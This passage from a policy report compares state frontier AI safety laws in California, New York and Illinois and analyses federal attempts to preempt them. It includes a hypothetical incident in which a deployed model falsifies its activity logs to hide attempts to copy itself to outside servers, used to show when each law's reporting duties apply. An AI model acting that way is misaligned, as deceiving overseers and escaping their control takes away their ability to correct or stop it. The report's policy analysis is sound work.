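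The finished Illinois law combines clauses from both earlier state laws. The framework's wording and the whistleblower protections come from California, while the 72-hour deadline, the state filing and the penalties come from New York. All three laws require large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another schedule. California allows a schedule "specified by" the developer, and New York allows one "agreed upon by" the regulator. Illinois uses both phrases in one sentence, so its drafters almost certainly worked from both texts.

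Some of the strictest wording in the New York and Illinois laws comes from SB 1047, a bill that California's governor vetoed. Illinois's audit clause is closer to SB 1047 than to California's or New York's law, neither of which it resembles. Both SB 1047 and the Illinois clause have the auditor examine the developer's internal controls closely, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel." Both also require the lead auditor to sign the report and the developer to keep it for five years after withdrawing the model. Illinois may have copied an intermediate bill, since early drafts of SB 53 also required audits. Under SB 1047, the 72-hour period would have begun when a developer learned facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred, and New York and Illinois now use the same words.

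The audit requirement has no equivalent in California or New York, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

The auditor checks only whether the company has substantially complied with the section on frameworks and public reports. The law does not require the auditor to test the models or judge whether the company's safeguards are strong enough, so a company that follows a weak framework could pass. Incident reporting is in a separate section, so the auditor would examine it only as far as the company's framework covers incident response. Even so, an outside auditor with access to unredacted documents could discover that a company had ignored its own framework.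 Regulators in California and New York would mostly have to learn this from the company itself, an employee or the press.

### What the companies asked for

Google started the campaign for Nevada's self-driving law, while California's frontier AI law, SB 53, came from advocacy groups. The California Legislature's official analysis lists the bill's source as Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. AI companies influenced the bill later, mostly by getting duties removed.

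The San Francisco Public Press reports that after industry lobbyists complained about early versions, amendments shortly before passage cut the fines, narrowed the whistleblower protections, relaxed the reporting rules and removed the audits. The American Prospect, a liberal magazine, also attributes the weakening partly to input from OpenAI and other large technology companies. Wiener did not respond to a request for his correspondence, and legislative officials declined to release it under an exemption for lawmakers' letters. The order of events makes influence very likely but does not show which company asked for which cut. By the standard applied to Nevada and California's car laws, this evidence is weaker than Anthropic's letter on SB 1047.

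One clause of SB 53 more closely matches a company's request. In August 2025, OpenAI publicly asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state law if they followed equivalent federal or European rules. The final law allows this only for incident reporting and only for federal rules that the state has approved. OpenAI afterward praised it as a path toward harmonization with the federal government. The request may not have led to the clause, since legislators could have wanted to avoid duplicate reports anyway.

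Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly before it passed, and it spent $200,000 on lobbying over the bill. Shen and Lim's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* notes that the company would still have preferred a consistent federal approach. Complying with the bill required little change from Anthropic, because it already published the kind of framework the bill required, as did OpenAI and Google. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 itself that the major developers had established such frameworks voluntarily.

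Companies' expertise shaped the state frontier AI laws more than any amendment did. Before there was a law, the companies had decided what a safety framework should contain and that each developer should set its own thresholds. Legislators made that practice a legal duty and added a penalty for false statements and broken promises, which benefited the public. The leading companies also benefited because they could mostly comply using documents they already had, much as carmakers benefited when states adopted the engineering scale that their own engineers had helped to write.

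Opposition was more public in New York. Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta concentrated their lobbying on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others, campaigned against Bores when he ran for Congress. Another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz spent more than $100,000 on digital advertisements in the weeks before Hochul's decision. Of the 79 letters legislators had received on the bill, 73 supported it.

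Gounardes said that he felt this pressure while negotiating, and that Hochul's office insisted on California's approach. But spending against the bill does not prove that the spenders wrote the final text. *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, quotes unnamed sources saying that Hochul's rewrite went beyond what Tech:NYC, the city's technology lobby, had sought. The group had indicated that it preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to California's. If the sources are right, Hochul wanted to match California's text for its own sake, and New York adopted concessions that industry had won in Sacramento, some of which the local lobby had not requested.

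Companies did not always take the same side. Brockman helped fund the campaign against Bores, yet OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke favorably of the New York law after Hochul signed it, and both called for a federal law. In Illinois in April 2026, OpenAI backed a different bill, SB 3444, which would have shielded frontier developers from liability for deaths or serious injuries to 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion in property damage. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". SB 315 has no such shield and, like the other two states' laws, leaves people's existing rights to sue intact.

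### One incident under each law

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue uses its newest frontier model to help with its research. At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 6, 2028, engineers find strong signs that the model has been falsifying its activity logs to hide attempts to copy itself to outside servers. They confirm it on Friday. Nobody has been hurt, and the behavior did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. Assume the company's lawyers agree that this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, so it counts as a critical safety incident. Assume also that the three laws still read as they did in December 2026.

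| Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report due | March 21, or March 25 if discovery means confirmation | 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 9 | 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 9 |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New AI office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Next regular summary | Next regular summary | Next regular summary |
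| Outside check | None required | None required | Next annual audit of the framework |
| Maximum penalty for a first failure to report | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

New York and Illinois require the report before the engineers are sure, because the 72 hours begin when they have good reason to believe an incident has occurred. The company would probably send the same short statement to all three states on Thursday, since it would gain nothing by delaying California's copy. If the model had put lives in imminent danger, the company would have had 24 hours under each law to notify the police or another suitable authority.

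No state would require the company to stop using the model. If the company promised in its framework to suspend a model that evades monitoring, it must do so or face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation in each state. If it promised only a review, a review is enough. If the company then makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. SB 1047 would have required the company to be able to shut the model down completely, and would have forbidden using it for anything but training, testing and legal compliance if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's original bill would also have barred the company from using the model in its research in that case.

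The public might not hear about the incident for a year or more. All three states exempt these reports from their public records laws and publish only annual summaries. California's and Illinois's summaries must be anonymized and aggregated, as must the incident figures in New York's. An engineer who thought the company was hiding the incident could report it to the attorney general. California and Illinois specifically protect the engineer from retaliation, but in New York the engineer would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

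Suppose instead that thieves copy the model's weights and nobody is hurt. Under SB 1047 and New York's original bill, the company would have had to report the theft within 72 hours if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. None of the three laws now requires a report until the theft leads to a death, an injury or a catastrophe, which could be months later.

### California's text as a national standard

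Newsom called SB 53 "a template for the nation", and officials elsewhere have used it as one. Hochul said New York's law created a "unified benchmark" among leading technology states, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. Julie Samuels, the head of Tech:NYC, told Fox News that aligning the two laws would help "create a de facto national standard".

Law firms disagree about whether that has happened. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory model with one core template. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging patchwork. Both describe the same laws, which share definitions and the ten subjects of the framework but differ on deadlines, filings, fees and audits.

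The requirements that the three laws share reach beyond those states, because a company publishes its framework on a website that anyone in the country can read. Where the laws differ, a company that wants a single procedure will follow the strictest rule. It will prepare reports within 72 hours, write its framework in the detail that New York requires, and, from 2028, need an auditor for Illinois. California's definitions, but not its reporting deadline or its lack of an audit requirement, have become close to a national standard.

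Each new state can add duties for AI companies because no federal law limits states to copying California's rules, as the Clean Air Act does for car emissions. The strictest state's law therefore determines how much the companies must do. The additions have been modest so far. The companies covered by the main duties all have more than $500 million in revenue, so a second filing or a yearly audit costs them little relative to their size. But differences between the states could grow. From January 2027, California's technology department must recommend updates each year to the definitions of frontier models and developers. If the legislature adopts any, New York's and Illinois's definitions will not change automatically.

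Whether early text has become locked in depends on whether it has spread, lasted, defeated attempts to change it and entered federal law. SB 53 has clearly spread. It has been in force for only 11 months, too short a time to judge whether it will last, and Congress has not adopted it. Attempts to change it have had mixed results. Both chambers of New York's legislature had passed a stricter text, but California's replaced most of it. Seven months after Hochul signed New York's bill, Illinois enacted the audits that California had dropped, so California's law did not prevent another state from going further. Bores had predicted this, saying New York's changes proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

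The audits are good evidence against lock-in of the law's overall strictness. They are weaker evidence about its individual clauses, because Illinois added them to California's text without rewriting what was already there. The best example is the clause on stolen weights, which requires an injury. Gounardes had regarded that requirement as a loophole and written his bill to close it. Illinois's legislators were willing to impose a duty that no other state had, yet they copied California's wording on theft unchanged. They may have agreed with it, or may not have wanted to reopen a definition that two states had already settled.

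New York may be the easiest place to change it, because its new office can adopt rules and the statute lets the office consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. The office could try to require reports of stolen weights without waiting for the legislature, much as California's motor vehicle department revised its rules on self-driving cars. A company could argue that the legislature deliberately removed that requirement in 2026, and a court might agree.

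## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Frontier AI companies have asked Congress for one federal standard because each additional state can impose new duties. Since 2025, members of Congress, the president and federal agencies have tried to override state AI laws, and one AI company has sued a state. By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the preemption proposals, and the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois were intact.

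### The ten-year moratorium

The moratorium that Senator Cruz sought in 2025 began in the House as part of a large tax and spending bill. The House text would have barred states and cities from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. It made exceptions for criminal penalties and for laws that treat AI like any other product. The House passed the bill 215–214 on May 22. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for it, said afterward that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had.

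Republican leaders put the moratorium in a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by simple majority. Senate rules require every provision of such a bill to deal mainly with federal spending or revenue, which a plain ban on state laws does not. Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the moratorium to require states that took a share of $500 million in new broadband grants to stop enforcing their AI laws. Opponents feared that the wording would also put much larger, older broadband grants at risk.

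Forty state attorneys general from both parties had opposed the House text, and 17 Republican governors wrote against the Senate's. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wanted to preserve her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version that exempted laws on child safety and personal likeness unless they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. She abandoned the deal a day later. Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

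The margin exaggerates opposition to preemption, because Cruz and other senators who favored it voted for removal once the compromise had collapsed. The vote is good evidence that a long ban on state rules with no federal duties in their place could not pass, but weak evidence of how many senators would accept preemption as part of a law that also regulated AI companies.

House leaders tried again to override state AI laws in November 2025, this time through the defense bill, and President Trump publicly supported them. Congress passes that bill every year, so supporters of the override hoped few members would vote against it over one clause. But a defense bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, and senators from both parties objected. The leaders gave up in early December. Thune and Peters had failed in much the same way in 2018, when they tried to attach their self-driving bill to a spending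 bill.

### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, days after that failure. The order told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states, and told the Commerce Department to publish a review of state AI laws within 90 days, naming the ones it considered onerous. The only state law the order criticized by name was Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems.

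The order also used broadband money to pressure states, as Cruz had. Congress created a $42 billion broadband grant program in 2021, and under the order a state with a law on the Commerce Department's list would lose whatever grant money remained after it had paid to build networks. Congress may attach conditions to grants if it states them clearly, but an agency may add only conditions that the statute permits, and the 2021 statute does not mention AI laws. The order applies the condition only as far as federal law allows, so a state that lost money would have a reasonable case for getting it back. The threat could still sway a legislature that did not want to wait for a court.

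The order's exemption for state child-safety laws, which many summaries mention, applies only to the bill it asks White House advisers to draft for Congress. The advisers are not to propose preempting state laws on child safety, data centers or a state's own use of AI. The sections on lawsuits and grants contain no such exemption.

The order gave two agencies instructions about preemption. It asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, although Congress gave that agency power over communications, not AI. The order also asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to issue a policy statement on when the federal ban on deception preempts state laws that require companies to alter truthful AI outputs.

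The FTC proposed its statement in July 2026. Under the order's theory, a company complies with a state ban on AI systems that produce discriminatory results by adjusting its model to give answers the company considers less accurate. The theory holds that giving customers those answers violates the federal ban on deception, so the company cannot obey both laws.

Each step is open to objection. A company that tells customers about the adjustment is not deceiving them, so it can usually comply with both laws. The FTC Act contains no preemption clause, and states have enforced their own consumer protection laws alongside it for decades. To make binding rules about deceptive practices, the FTC must follow a slower procedure that Congress prescribed, and a policy statement skips it. Courts would therefore treat the statement as the agency's opinion about preemption and, under *Wyeth*, give it only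 as much weight as its reasoning deserves.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, has contested every federal preemption move since the order. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), EPIC holds that neither a president nor an agency can override these laws. That claim is too broad to cover every agency, but it is fair when applied to the FTC and AI. Even if the FTC's theory succeeded, it would barely affect the frontier AI laws, which require companies to publish documents and report incidents but do not dictate a model's answers.

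Charlie Bullock, who had analyzed the order's legal weaknesses in 2025, traces the change in the administration's priorities to April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model called Mythos with unprecedented hacking abilities. Until then, Bullock writes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), administration officials had dismissed national security risks from AI and dealt with the issue mainly by trying to preempt state safety laws. In early June, Trump signed another order, which set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models but did not repeal the first order.

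### The lawsuits over Colorado and Minnesota

Colorado's 2024 law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" when AI systems influenced decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Governor Polis signed it despite public misgivings and asked legislators to revise it. They later postponed its start to June 30, 2026.

In April 2026 Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued to stop the law before it took effect. It argued mainly that the law violated the First Amendment by dictating what its models could output. The Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later, its first intervention against a state AI law since the executive order. It argued that the law violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by restricting discrimination in general but allowing discrimination meant to increase diversity. Neither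 argument depended on a federal AI statute or on the executive order.

In May, Colorado replaced the law with one that drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and relies mainly on telling people when an automated system has affected a decision about them. The new law takes effect in January 2027.

Colorado repealed its AI law before any court ruled on whether it was constitutional, so xAI's suit resolved very little, although Addicting Info's October explainer, *Who gets to regulate AI?*, calls the state "the test case". A court will not normally decide whether a repealed law was valid, and to continue the suit, xAI would have to show that the new law harms it. The suit may have hastened the repeal, but Polis and the legislature had been looking for a replacement for two years, so it is hard to say how much the federal government achieved by joining.

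In an early ruling, a federal judge refused to block Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images. Such a refusal normally settles only whether a state may enforce its law while the case continues, so the challengers could still win. The case has limited relevance to frontier AI laws, because states have long had the power to punish sexual abuse and harassment, and a ban on one harmful use of AI needs less justification than a duty imposed on everyone who trains a large model.

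### The dormant Commerce Clause after *Ross*

The executive order also directed the task force to argue that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. This argument does not require a federal AI statute either, which makes it attractive while Congress has not passed one. Its greatest obstacle is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023).

In 2018 California voters banned the in-state sale of pork from pigs whose mothers had been kept in cages too small to turn around in. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork, and nearly all of it comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere had to rebuild their barns or give up the California market. Two farm groups sued.

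The farm groups argued first that a state may not pass a law whose main practical effects fall outside its borders. All nine justices rejected that as a general rule, because many ordinary state laws have such effects. The groups also relied on the *Pike* test, which compares a law's burden on commerce with its local benefits. They lost 5–4, but the five justices had different reasons. Justices Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett thought judges had no way to weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral objection to cruelty. Justices Sotomayor and Kagan thought the groups had not alleged a heavy enough burden. The other four would have let the claim continue, and Barrett agreed with them that the burden was substantial.

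A challenge to California's SB 53 would be weaker on the facts than the pork case. SB 53 treats companies from every state alike. It requires documents and reports, and a company can sell the same model in California as everywhere else, whereas the pork rule made farmers in Iowa rebuild their barns to raise their animals differently. Since the pork rule survived, SB 53's requirement to publish a safety plan should too.

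The split among the justices nevertheless leaves challengers an argument. Barrett voted against the farmers because she thought a moral benefit could not be weighed against a monetary cost. California justifies SB 53 on grounds of public safety, which courts have weighed against burdens on interstate commerce before. In *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways* (1981), the Supreme Court struck down Iowa's ban on certain long trucks partly because the state could not show that they were more dangerous than shorter ones. A state defending a frontier AI law might likewise have trouble proving that it prevents disasters, since those disasters have not happened. The outcome would then depend on the burden on interstate commerce, which is light under the present laws. It would be much heavier under a law like SB 1047, since a developer that had to withhold or redesign a model to satisfy one state would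 in practice do so for the whole country.

### The Great American AI Act

Because the moratorium had failed, some members of Congress were offering federal duties in exchange for preemption by 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a 269-page discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Two more members from each party joined them.

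The draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, although they could still regulate how people use or deploy one. In return, companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks much like those the states require, with penalties of up to $1 million a day.

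Trahan's office published a list of affected laws, including a California law that requires developers to summarize their training data and part of another on marking AI-generated content. The office also said that the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but the draft does not distinguish this from preemption. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm commentary, concluded that the draft could preempt all three. The Washington Examiner, in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, reported that the draft would not override such laws, which is hard to reconcile with the list from Trahan's office.

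Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft turned the states' floor into "a federal ceiling". His group had already paid for advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed the preemption. Some Republicans also objected. The *Examiner* reports that Representative Chip Roy of Texas called preemption a "non-starter".

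Bullock considers the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety that anyone had yet proposed, but he thinks its preemption was broad enough to make the draft harmful on balance. He wanted Congress to fix it and pass it. The preemption was broad because the word "development" could cover state rules on copyright, privacy or discrimination if they affected how a company trained its models. The draft contained no federal duties on most of those subjects.

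Timing was another difficulty. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) points out that federal oversight depends on model-testing methods and qualified assessors that do not yet exist and could take years to develop. Preemption requires only a sentence of legislation, so if Congress enacts it together with federal oversight, state laws could lose force long before the federal rules can be enforced. The Democratic senators who opposed the self-driving bill in 2018 had raised the same objection.

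### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan rewrote the draft over seven weeks and introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23. They dropped the three-year limit on preemption but narrowed the subjects it covered. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill is meant to preempt state law only on the functions it takes over, and it is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

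The federal duties are stricter than those in any of the three state laws.

| Subject | Three state laws | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Content of safety frameworks | Each company chooses its own safeguards | Commerce Department sets minimum requirements |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit in Illinois only, on whether the company follows its framework | Yearly audit for large developers; licensed assessors also judge whether the largest developers' safeguards are adequate |
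| Theft of model weights | Report if it leads to death or injury | Report in every case |
| Power to stop a dangerous model | None | Commerce Secretary may suspend it by emergency order |
| Maximum penalty for the main duties | $1 million per violation, rising to $3 million in New York and Illinois | $1 million per violation per day |

The bill also sets different size thresholds from the states. It defines a large developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, which would cover some heavily funded start-ups that fall short of the states' $500 million revenue test. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and more than $10 billion in AI spending would have to hire a licensed assessor. An emergency order could initially last up to 45 days and then 90 more. The Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding of imminent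 catastrophic risk.

Section 9 of the *FRONTIER Act* bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, reports of safety incidents, or disclosures about catastrophic risk. States would keep their generally applicable laws, rules on how people use AI, laws protecting minors, and control over their own purchases of AI. A state attorney general who opted in could receive companies' reports and sue to enforce the federal duties.

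The word "new" could refer to obligations that a state creates after the bill becomes law, in which case SB 53, already in force, would survive. It could also refer to any obligation beyond the federal ones. The bill says that no state may "adopt or enforce" such a requirement, which suggests that it would preempt existing laws too, and the sponsors' summary confirms this intent. A court applying the presumption against preemption might still ask why Congress added the word "new".

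The three subjects do not match the federal duties exactly. The ban on state incident-reporting rules covers safety and security incidents involving any AI model, but the federal reporting duty applies only to companies that train frontier models. A state therefore could not require a smaller developer to report that hackers had stolen its model, except under a general law such as one on data breaches, even though no federal duty would require that report.

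The clause is also narrower than its sponsors may have wanted. Section 9 does not expressly preempt a state law that forbids the release of an unreasonably dangerous model, as SB 1047 would have done, because such a law does not require a disclosure, audit or incident report. A company would have to argue that the law obstructed the federal system of emergency orders, much as Honda argued in *Geier* that an airbag lawsuit obstructed federal plans. The June draft would have preempted such a law outright, as a regulation of development.

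Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, had opposed the June draft because it considered the preemption clause too broad. It endorsed the revised bill, according to a press release reposted by Capitol Releases. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the preemption of state safeguards and the lack of a whistleblower channel. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office defended a uniform national standard as the way to prevent a patchwork of state regulations.

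The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's bill-tracking record, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed no further action as of September.

### The Senate talks and the November proposals

Senate negotiators were meanwhile discussing a law with stronger federal powers. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which summarizes a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, the leaders of the talks in September were Cruz, the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and John Thune, the majority leader. Thune had sponsored the failed self-driving bill of 2017.

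Their bill would create a duty of care, requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws, but the senators had not published a text, so nobody outside the talks could tell which ones. They had not settled how much power the government should have or who would test the models. Cruz had canceled a committee session on AI before the August recess and said in September that the committee might hold one.

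In October *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Anthropic had supported SB 53 while saying it would prefer a federal law. These positions are consistent, but the draft suggests that the company's support for federal regulation did not extend to everything already in the House bill.

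Two proposals in November moved away from a federal ceiling. Trahan offered revisions to the FRONTIER Act that would let stronger state laws stand, giving up what her Republican partner had presented as one of the bargain's main benefits. On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, provide for outside checks and civil penalties, and allow the government to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger.

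In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy says that it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. The sponsors were still seeking advice on the text. A clause that preserves "stronger" state laws must specify who decides whether a law is stronger, and how to treat one that is stricter in some respects and looser in others.

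These bills too will expire in January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress. The change makes a bare moratorium less likely and ends Cruz's chairmanship of the Commerce Committee. It does not guarantee a federal floor, because a bill will still need 60 votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Both parties are also divided internally, since a Democrat helped write the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause and a Republican is a sponsor of the SAFE AI outline.

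### Three state duties under a moratorium, a ceiling and a floor

A developer with $2 billion in annual revenue that has spent $4 billion on AI in the past three years has three duties under state law. California requires it to publish and follow a safety framework and forbids it to retaliate against whistleblowers. From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require it to hire an auditor every year.

The table below assumes that Congress passes a law on March 1, 2027. The moratorium uses the House text of 2025, and the ceiling is the FRONTIER Act as introduced. The SAFE AI Act has no text yet, so the floor combines the FRONTIER Act's duties with a clause preserving stricter state laws.

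| State duty | Ten-year moratorium | Ceiling | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (California) | No enforcement until March 2037; no federal duty | No state enforcement; federal duty by March 2028 | State duty continues; federal duty by March 2028 |
| No retaliation against whistleblowers (California) | Uncertain | Probably survives | Survives |
| Yearly audit (Illinois) | No enforcement until March 2037; no federal duty | State duty never starts; federal audit by March 2028 | State duty starts in January 2028; federal audit by March 2028 |

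Until 2037, the moratorium would prevent California from penalizing the company under SB 53 for deleting its framework from its website. The company might keep the document for its customers, but it could abandon any promise in it without penalty. The whistleblower rule is harder to classify. California could argue that the rule regulates how employers treat their staff, not AI models. The company would reply that the rule applies only to frontier developers and exists to expose risks from their models.

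The ceiling would leave a gap of up to a year in the framework requirement. Section 9 has no delayed start date, so California would lose its power in March 2027, while the company would have until March 2028 to meet the federal requirement. The company would then face stricter rules than before, including federal minimum standards and daily penalties, and California's attorney general could opt in to enforce them. Congress could close the gap by delaying preemption until the federal duties began. Whistleblower protection should survive, because it does not require the company itself to disclose, audit or report anything.

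A federal floor would leave no gap, but the company would have two sets of obligations. One audit might satisfy both governments, since Illinois can accept an equivalent federal rule that includes audits. California accepts equivalent federal rules only for incident reports, so the company's framework would have to meet both state and federal requirements.

The options differ most when a state later wants to change its law. Suppose that in 2031 Illinois decides that auditors should judge whether this company's safeguards are adequate, as well as whether it follows them. Under the floor, the legislature could amend its act. Under the moratorium it would have to wait six more years, while under the June draft's three-year bar it would have regained the power to amend the act in 2030. Under the FRONTIER Act, which has no end date, Illinois would have to persuade Congress to change the law. The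 company is too small for the federal assessors who judge adequacy, and the Commerce Department could not extend their assessments to it because the bill lets the department raise the size thresholds but not lower them.

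## Arguments from this history about AI safety bills

Supporters and opponents of federal preemption for AI both cite self-driving cars, and some cite drones. They argue that frontier AI resembles cars, so the same split of power between Congress and the states would have the same results for AI as it had for cars. The argument fails if they have the history wrong, or if AI differs from cars in whatever produced those results.

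Drones and self-driving cars are also only two cases, and advocates can cite whichever one supports their position. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reviews a longer list that includes aviation, nuclear power and food labels. It finds that Congress rarely overrides state law on a new technology without putting a federal rule in its place.

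### The case for early preemption

Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, set out this case in R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. The self-driving bills of 2017 would have put the cars on more roads sooner.
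2. The cars are safer than human drivers, so the delay added to an "invisible graveyard" of people whom the technology would have saved.
3. State AI laws will delay useful AI in the same way, and more than 1,500 state proposals are pending.
4. Congress should therefore bar states from regulating AI development, meaning "training, evaluating, and launching leading models."

Crash figures support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer. But Frazier and Thierer also write that the bills failed despite "clear evidence" of this, and nobody had such evidence in 2017. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in October 2020, and the insurers' comparison with human drivers covers crashes from 2021 on.

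The essay opens with the 278,000 people who died on American roads from 2018 to 2024. Frazier and Thierer concede that the bills would not have prevented all of these deaths, but a rough calculation suggests that they would have prevented very few. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. To prevent even 1% of road deaths, or about 400 a year, cars that never killed anyone would have to drive about 32 billion of those miles. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven less than a hundredth of that distance without a driver. The House bill would eventually have let each manufacturer build 100,000 exempt cars a year. If each car drove 60,000 miles a year, about what Waymo's California cars do, 100,000 cars would cover 0.2% of the country's driving.

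The claim that a lack of legal permission held self-driving cars back is also weak, since Texas had little service for years after legalizing them. Frazier and Thierer write that just ten cities have authorized the cars, but 26 states allowed full deployment by April 2026, and many states don't let their cities decide.

Their account of the 2017 bills seems inconsistent. They dismiss the safety groups' objections as "rubbish" because the preemption was "relatively minimal" and left states free to regulate the roads. If that is right, the bills would have left most state permit rules in place and done little to speed up the cars' deployment. But if the preemption was broad enough to remove those rules, the objections were reasonable. Robohub's *The senate's automated driving bill could squash state authority* (2017) warned that the Senate bill could displace many state functions, including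 licensing, insurance and traffic law, though it called the House bill's preemption modest. R Street's own Ian Adams raised the opposite concern in *Self-driving cars are setting the stage for regulatory battle*, arguing that states could misuse powers such as vehicle registration to control the cars' design even after Congress preempted them.

Trucks support the argument better. California's ban kept driverless truck companies off its roads for years, and R Street Institute's *R Street promotes 'AMERICA DRIVES Act' to accelerate autonomous vehicle deployment* describes state rules requiring a human on board as a patchwork that stifles interstate commerce. A truck must obey the rules of every state it crosses, so one state's ban can disrupt a whole route. Congress could fix this by overriding the bans, as the 2026 highway bill would allow, and still let states regulate everything else.

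Roth (2023), in the law journal note *Regulating the Future*, starts from the same patchwork but concludes that NHTSA should write new safety standards, partly because consumers distrust self-driving cars and national standards would reassure them. On this view, both the lack of a federal rule and the variety of state ones did harm. The 2017 House bill would have required a federal safety rule within two years. Frazier and Thierer's proposal for AI names no federal duty for developers, so it offers less in exchange for preemption than the bill they hold up as a model.

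Their proposal may also face a constitutional obstacle. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that the Supreme Court has held that Congress may not bar states from legislating unless federal law also regulates private actors. The Court set this rule in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), which struck down a federal ban on state laws legalizing sports betting. Congress could probably satisfy this rule by giving developers a federal right to train models free of state rules, much as the Airline Deregulation Act gave airlines a right to set their own fares. But Congress would then be openly choosing to deregulate, which most sponsors of preemption say they do not want.

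The figure of 1,500 pending proposals also overstates the threat. Fu and Phillips-Robins report that 41 states passed 107 laws dealing directly with AI in 2024, most of them narrow. Twenty-two states banned AI-made sexual images of children or of people who had not consented, and 17 passed laws on political advertising. Only Colorado's law placed broad duties on developers, and Colorado replaced it before it took effect.

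### The case for letting states lead

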